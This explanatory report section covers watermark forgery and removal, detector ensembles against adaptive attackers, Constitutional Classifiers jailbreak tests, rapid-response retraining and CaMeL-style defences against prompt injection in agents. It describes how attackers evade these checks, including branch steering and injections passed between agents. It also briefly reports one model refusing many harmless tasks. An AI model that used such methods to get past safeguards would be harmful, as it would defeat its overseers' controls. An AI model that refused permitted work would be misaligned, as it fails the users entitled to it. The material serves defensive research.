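An attacker doesn't need the key to forge or remove a green-list watermark. By comparing enough marked and unmarked text, they can estimate which tokens are green, then use more of them to forge the watermark or fewer to remove it. Some newer watermarks prevent this because no efficient method can distinguish marked from unmarked output without the key, but an attacker can still try to remove them by rewriting the text. An attacker who can query the detector can also keep editing until the verdict changes, which is easier if the detector returns a score.

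A single detector cannot resist both edits and forgery. Suppose a model writes a long, watermarked medical leaflet that advises two tablets a day, and someone changes "two" to "twelve". A detector robust to small edits will still find the watermark, so the dangerous leaflet will seem to come from the model. A detector that is unforgeable in the strict sense accepts only text that the model produced word for word, so an attacker can evade it by changing a single comma.

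Zhao and colleagues explain that the owner can avoid this conflict by running two algorithms on the same watermarked text. One tolerates edits and is used to detect machine-written text, while the other accepts only exact output and is used to decide whether the model's owner is responsible. The altered leaflet would be detected as machine-written but not attributed to the owner. The owner can also let the public check attribution without making forgery possible, although existing schemes that allow this are either not very robust or not very efficient.

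With many existing watermarks, a dishonest model owner could also cheat by constructing a key that makes a picture made by a person appear to be marked. For some schemes, owners can rule this out by publishing a commitment to the key beforehand, which fixes the key without revealing it.

### Copying an agent's marked actions

An AI agent's choices can also carry a watermark, for example when the agent favours "green" tools. Whether an action is green depends on a secret key and the previous action. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested such watermarks on five open-weight models. Earlier methods used each tool's exact name, so renaming the tools destroyed the watermark. Ji and colleagues grouped tools by meaning instead. Their detector found 49% to 66% of watermarked records at a 1% false positive rate after the tools' names and descriptions were rewritten,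 compared with 5% to 17% for the exact-name method. On unaltered records, it found 71% to 84%, compared with 100% for the exact-name method.

Grouping actions by meaning initially made forgery easy. Because the groups were public, an attacker who saw one marked record could work out which groups were green and choose new actions from them. This succeeded every time. Ji and colleagues then used the key to divide the actions into secret groups. Eight secret yes-or-no divisions create at most 256 groups, so most new actions fell into a group the attacker had already seen, and forgery still succeeded 21% of the time. With 64 divisions, almost no new actions fell into a group the attacker had seen, and the success rate in the main setup dropped to 1.2%, no higher than the detector's false positive rate.

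The key did not stop an attacker who copied marked actions. The attacker linked pairs of consecutive actions from the owner's records into new sequences, which passed the detector 76% to 98% of the time, about as often as the owner's own records did. The attacker did not need to guess the key, because the owner's agent had already produced every pair. Shuffling the copied actions broke up the pairs, and the shuffled sequences never passed the detector on the one model tested.

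When the detector considered the previous two actions instead of one, the copying attack's success rate fell from 93% to 8%, but it rose to 98% when the attacker knew about the change and copied longer runs of actions. The improvement therefore depended on the attacker not knowing how many previous actions the detector considered, which is part of its design. Ji and colleagues suggest checking for near-duplicates of the owner's past records, which would help against repeated submissions, but they leave the copying attack as an open problem.

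### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature is a short code computed from a file's exact contents with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the file has changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, maintains a standard for attaching signed records of a file's origin and edits.

A valid signature is strong evidence that the key's owner signed that exact file, unless someone has stolen the key. It doesn't prove that the content is true, because a camera can sign a photo of a screen showing a fake.

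A missing signature proves little when few people sign their work. Suppose half the photos in a collection are fakes, no fake has a valid signature, and 5% of the genuine photos do. The chance that an unsigned photo is fake is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%

which is barely more than before anyone checked. If 95% of genuine photos had signatures, the chance would be 95%. Sites that drop the signed record when they resave a picture lower the share of genuine photos with signatures, and so make a missing one less informative.

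Someone passing off a fake photo gains by removing an AI watermark, and editing the picture may be enough to do it. They gain nothing by removing a camera's signature, and to add a valid one they need the private key or a camera that will sign a photo of the fake. A missing AI watermark is weak evidence that a person made something, because the content may come from a model that doesn't add watermarks or from an open model whose user has switched the watermark off.

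## What do more detectors, faster updates and limits on the system add?

No detector described so far catches every attack from someone who adapts to it. A defender can add more detectors, update them quickly after a miss, or design the system so that a miss does less damage.

### Two detectors that each miss 10%

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks an input if either one flags it. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attacks. If they miss the same attacks, the second detector adds nothing and the system still misses 10%. For two detectors with the same miss rate m and a correlation of ρ between their misses,

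share missed by both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent mistakes.

All these figures are averages over some collection of attacks. An attacker who knows about both detectors doesn't pick from that collection at random, but searches for an input that both miss. The search is the same as in an adaptive test, with one more term:

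attack loss(x) + λ₁ × max(0, s₁(x) − t₁) + λ₂ × max(0, s₂(x) − t₂)

If an attacker's search finds an input that both detectors miss, the attacker can keep sending it and it will get through every time. This can happen even if the detectors made independent mistakes on earlier attacks. An attacker who only guesses will also get through eventually. If each detector misses 10% of random attempts, the attacker needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success against one detector, and 299 against two detectors whose mistakes are independent.

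Adding detectors can also increase false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of benign inputs, the pair flags between 1% and 2%, and ten detectors with independent false alarms flag 9.6%. To keep the pair's total at 1%, the defender would have to cut each detector's false alarm rate to about 0.5%, and each would then miss more than 10% of attacks. If the detectors' mistakes are independent, blocking an input only when both flag it would cut false alarms to 0.01% but raise missed attacks to 19%.

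Experiments on altered images support the pessimistic view that simply adding detectors is unlikely to help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested three defences built from weaker ones against an adaptive attacker and concluded that "ensembles of weak defenses are not strong". *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) combined four detectors that had already been trained on adaptive attacks. Under such attacks, the single detectors had AUROCs of 0.26 to 0.36 and the combination had 0.55, but to catch 95% of the attacks the combination would have had to flag 73% of clean images. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on stacked filters and Zhou and Wang's averages of scores that pointed the wrong way also support this view.

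### Detectors trained from written rules

Anthropic uses several detectors together to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical or biological weapons. A method that works for only one question is much less useful to a person without training, who would need help with many steps.

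Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained detectors on synthetic examples. They began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The permitted list for chemistry includes explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals. They then generated the training data in four steps:

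1. A language model without safety training writes questions that cover every category, along with answers to them.
2. Automated tools translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them using known jailbreak methods.
3. A language model invents further attacks based on descriptions of known ones.
4. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless text.

The permitted categories produce harmless examples that resemble the restricted ones, the kind that Li and colleagues found missing from common prompt-injection datasets.

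One detector screens the user's prompt. The other scores the model's answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimated that 183 took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. Participants knew the system's general design. To earn a reward of up to $15,000, they had to find one method that made the model answer ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports contained a method that worked on all ten questions, although nine contained one that worked on more than six.

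The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. A later version for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked over 95% of a set of generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. However, the 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so the evidence that the method resists determined attackers comes from a different system than the evidence that it rarely refuses ordinary traffic. The later method wrongly refused about 1.7% of traffic when its rules covered the prototype's wider range of weapons.

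Sharma and colleagues also measured what each detector added, using a sample of prompts from the attacks on the prototype. The attack success rate was 14% with safety training alone, 2% with the prompt detector and 0.5% with both detectors. The answer detector therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the prompt detector. We can't tell whether the two detectors' mistakes were independent without also knowing the answer detector's miss rate on all attacks.

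### Judging the prompt and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could split a request into pieces scattered through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The disguised answers worked because the answer detector wasn't given the prompt.

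Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of graduate-level science questions correctly when not under attack, but only 32% and 49% under two attacks that used these methods. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that weaken the model less.

The new design evaluates the answer together with the prompt. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, screens all traffic using almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model trained as a detector, and the system combines the scores from the probe and the detector.

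The table compares four designs, starting with a later implementation of the 2025 design. Compute is shown relative to that design. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| Design | Computing cost | Refusals in normal use | Attack queries | Serious jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer detectors | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
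| One detector for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small detector, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe plus detector | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The last design needs far less computation than the first and refuses only one request in 2,000, although some of the reduction in computation comes from newer models and faster software. The evidence that it is harder to jailbreak is weaker. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also used different rewards, questions and protected models. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last design in about 1,700 hours, but experts outside the reward programme found some for the third design, using considerable effort and automated tools.

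These experiments also give some support to combining detectors that use different signals. The probe and a separate detector agreed less about which attacks were suspicious than two separate detectors did, and combining them stopped more attacks. But the test used a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, and the researchers chose the weights on the same set, so it doesn't show how often a single new attack would defeat both detectors.

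### Updating after an attack gets through

A defender can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to stop them from working for long. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a prompt detector can learn to block a kind of jailbreak from a single example. Their best method has three steps:

1. The defender notices a successful jailbreak.
2. A language model writes 1,000 variants that copy the method but ask for other harmful things.
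3. The defender retrains the detector on the variants and on benign prompts, then sets its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

The tests covered six kinds of jailbreak on three language models that are now old. With one observed example of each kind, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on altered versions, such as requests in a different code. Across both sets of attacks, 12% succeeded when the detector trained only on copies of the observed examples, and 1.3% succeeded when it trained on variants of them.

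The altered versions were fixed attacks that the researchers chose, so nobody searched for a jailbreak that would beat the retrained detector. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the updating works may be able to exploit it. Such attackers might, for example, poison the examples that the defender trains on.

The attack also keeps working until the update is in place:

successes before the update = successes per day × (days to notice + days to update)

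Suppose an attack succeeds 200 times a day, and the defender takes five days to notice it and another day to update. The attack succeeds 1,200 times in all. Updating in an hour would prevent about 190 of those successes, while noticing the attack after one day would prevent 800.

Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognise harmful answers after users have received them, for example through a review too slow to run during a conversation. In their tests, a language model did this, and they treated its judgements as correct. A real reviewer may not recognise a disguised answer, and updating can't start until someone does. Rapid updating also helps little if the first successful attack causes most of the harm, as when an attacker steals a whole database.

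### A plan that untrusted text cannot change

Updating a detector still depends on recognising the attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a design for AI agents that restricts what an injection can do even if it goes undetected. CaMeL relies on where text came from, which is harder for an attacker to change than the wording.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report and email the summary to a colleague, Priya. Someone has hidden an instruction in the report to email it to an outside address. Following the account of CaMeL that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) give in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the agent would handle the request in four steps:

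1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the report. It writes a short program that opens the report, gets a summary and sends it to Priya.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the report's text in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the report and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send an email even if it follows the hidden instruction.
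4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the values against policies, such as a rule against emailing private data to people who lack permission to read it.

The hidden instruction can't add a second email, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the report. This property is called control-flow integrity. The instruction can still change the summary's contents. If the program took Priya's address from the report, the instruction could also change who receives the email, and only the policies in the fourth step could prevent that.

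Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, estimated how often the fixed plan is enough by sorting the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97, the attack needs an action that the plan would normally never include, such as a payment when the user asked only for a list of transactions. In the other 47, the plan already includes the actions the attacker needs.

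### What the restrictions cost

An agent that has to plan everything in advance can't add a step when it finds something unexpected. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put the original system's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much planning in advance reduces task completion with newer models, using tasks that several agents carry out together. The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack and with CaMeL's policies turned off. The everyday tasks are from a version of AgentDojo, and the industrial ones are about monitoring equipment.

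| Model | Everyday, no CaMeL | Everyday, CaMeL | Industrial, no CaMeL | Industrial, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 20.5% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the cost tends to be smaller for more capable models. GPT-5.5 fits this trend well, but Claude Fable 5 lost 21 percentage points on the industrial tasks, more than GPT-4.1 did. (Fable 5 also refused many of the harmless everyday tasks, which lowered its scores there.)

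The policies cause a further large drop in the share of tasks completed. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the banking tasks, it completed 67% without policies and 37.5% with them. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 53% to 29%, for another agent that plans first. Without data rules, only four attacks on that agent succeeded in 949 runs, and the rules stopped all four. Rules like these block many harmless plans because ordinary tasks often use outside text in a sensitive action, such as paying the amount on an invoice. These tests used fixed attacks, so the small number of successes is weak evidence that an agent doesn't need the rules.

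Garby and colleagues reduced this drawback with an agent called Randori. Before the agent reads any outside data, its planner can mark a particular piece of that data as trusted. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks always on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was listed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

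### What an attacker can still do

Rules about where text came from can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one that arrives the same way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a web agent that can't do tasks like "find the email from my boss and do what it says", because untrusted text would determine the steps. In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's planner sometimes got around this restriction. For a task that required following a file's instructions, it wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. Without policies, this let the attacker control the agent again.

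CaMeL's data tracking can also fail. Garby and colleagues found that it marks a variable as depending on a secret only when the program runs a line that changes the variable. A variable that stays the same because a bank balance is high therefore reveals something about the balance but isn't marked. CaMeL also restarts failed programs outside its data tracking, so each failure can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated restarts can reveal the rest. An injection can't write the program, so an attacker can probably exploit these leaks only if the program already has the right structure. Randori runs in a language with a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of tracking error.

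Another weakness appears when agents give instructions to one another. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an agent using CaMeL asked a second agent, also using CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of a database, and included the summary in the request. The second agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read an injection hidden in the summary and emailed the data to an outsider.

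To solve this, the researchers send instructions and data separately, and an interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. On the everyday tasks, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the separation. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test was not very demanding. The argument for the separation therefore depends more on its design than on these results. The separation also reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate from 73.2% to 66.0%, and GPT-4.1's from 38.1% to 24.7%.

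Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen need more complicated plans, because the planner can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that such plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. An attacker can't add a branch but can influence which one the agent takes, for example with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and using a second vision model to confirm the first one's reading of the screen. Attacks designed to evade these checks got past both.

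They report that their system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, and with one attempt it falls to 28%. The system also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tries to limit the damage by giving each branch its own data rules in advance, so a permission the agent needs in one branch doesn't apply in the others.

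### Choosing between the measures

The harm from a repeated attack is roughly

attempts per day × success rate × days until the update × harm per success

Extra detectors lower the success rate of attackers who don't adapt, and attackers who adapt need longer to find an attack that works. In Anthropic's tests, the four universal jailbreaks for the first design took an average of 27 hours each to find, while the only one for the detector that reads the whole exchange took 100 hours. Faster updates reduce the number of days an attack keeps working. CaMeL, which limits what the system can do, prevents some attacks, and its policies can reduce the harm from the rest.

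The best choice depends on the attacker. Faster updates help against a spammer who needs thousands of successes, but do very little against a thief who needs only one. CaMeL does not help against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trusted and the harm is in the answer itself. Tallam and Miller point out that trusting the request also leaves agents vulnerable, since an attacker may trick a user into submitting a harmful one.

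An agent that pays bills could use all three. CaMeL would stop a bill from adding new actions, and a detector could catch crude forgeries and be updated with the ones it missed. A policy could cap payments to new recipients at, say, $200 a day. A forged bill good enough to fool the detector would cost at most $200 a day until someone noticed.
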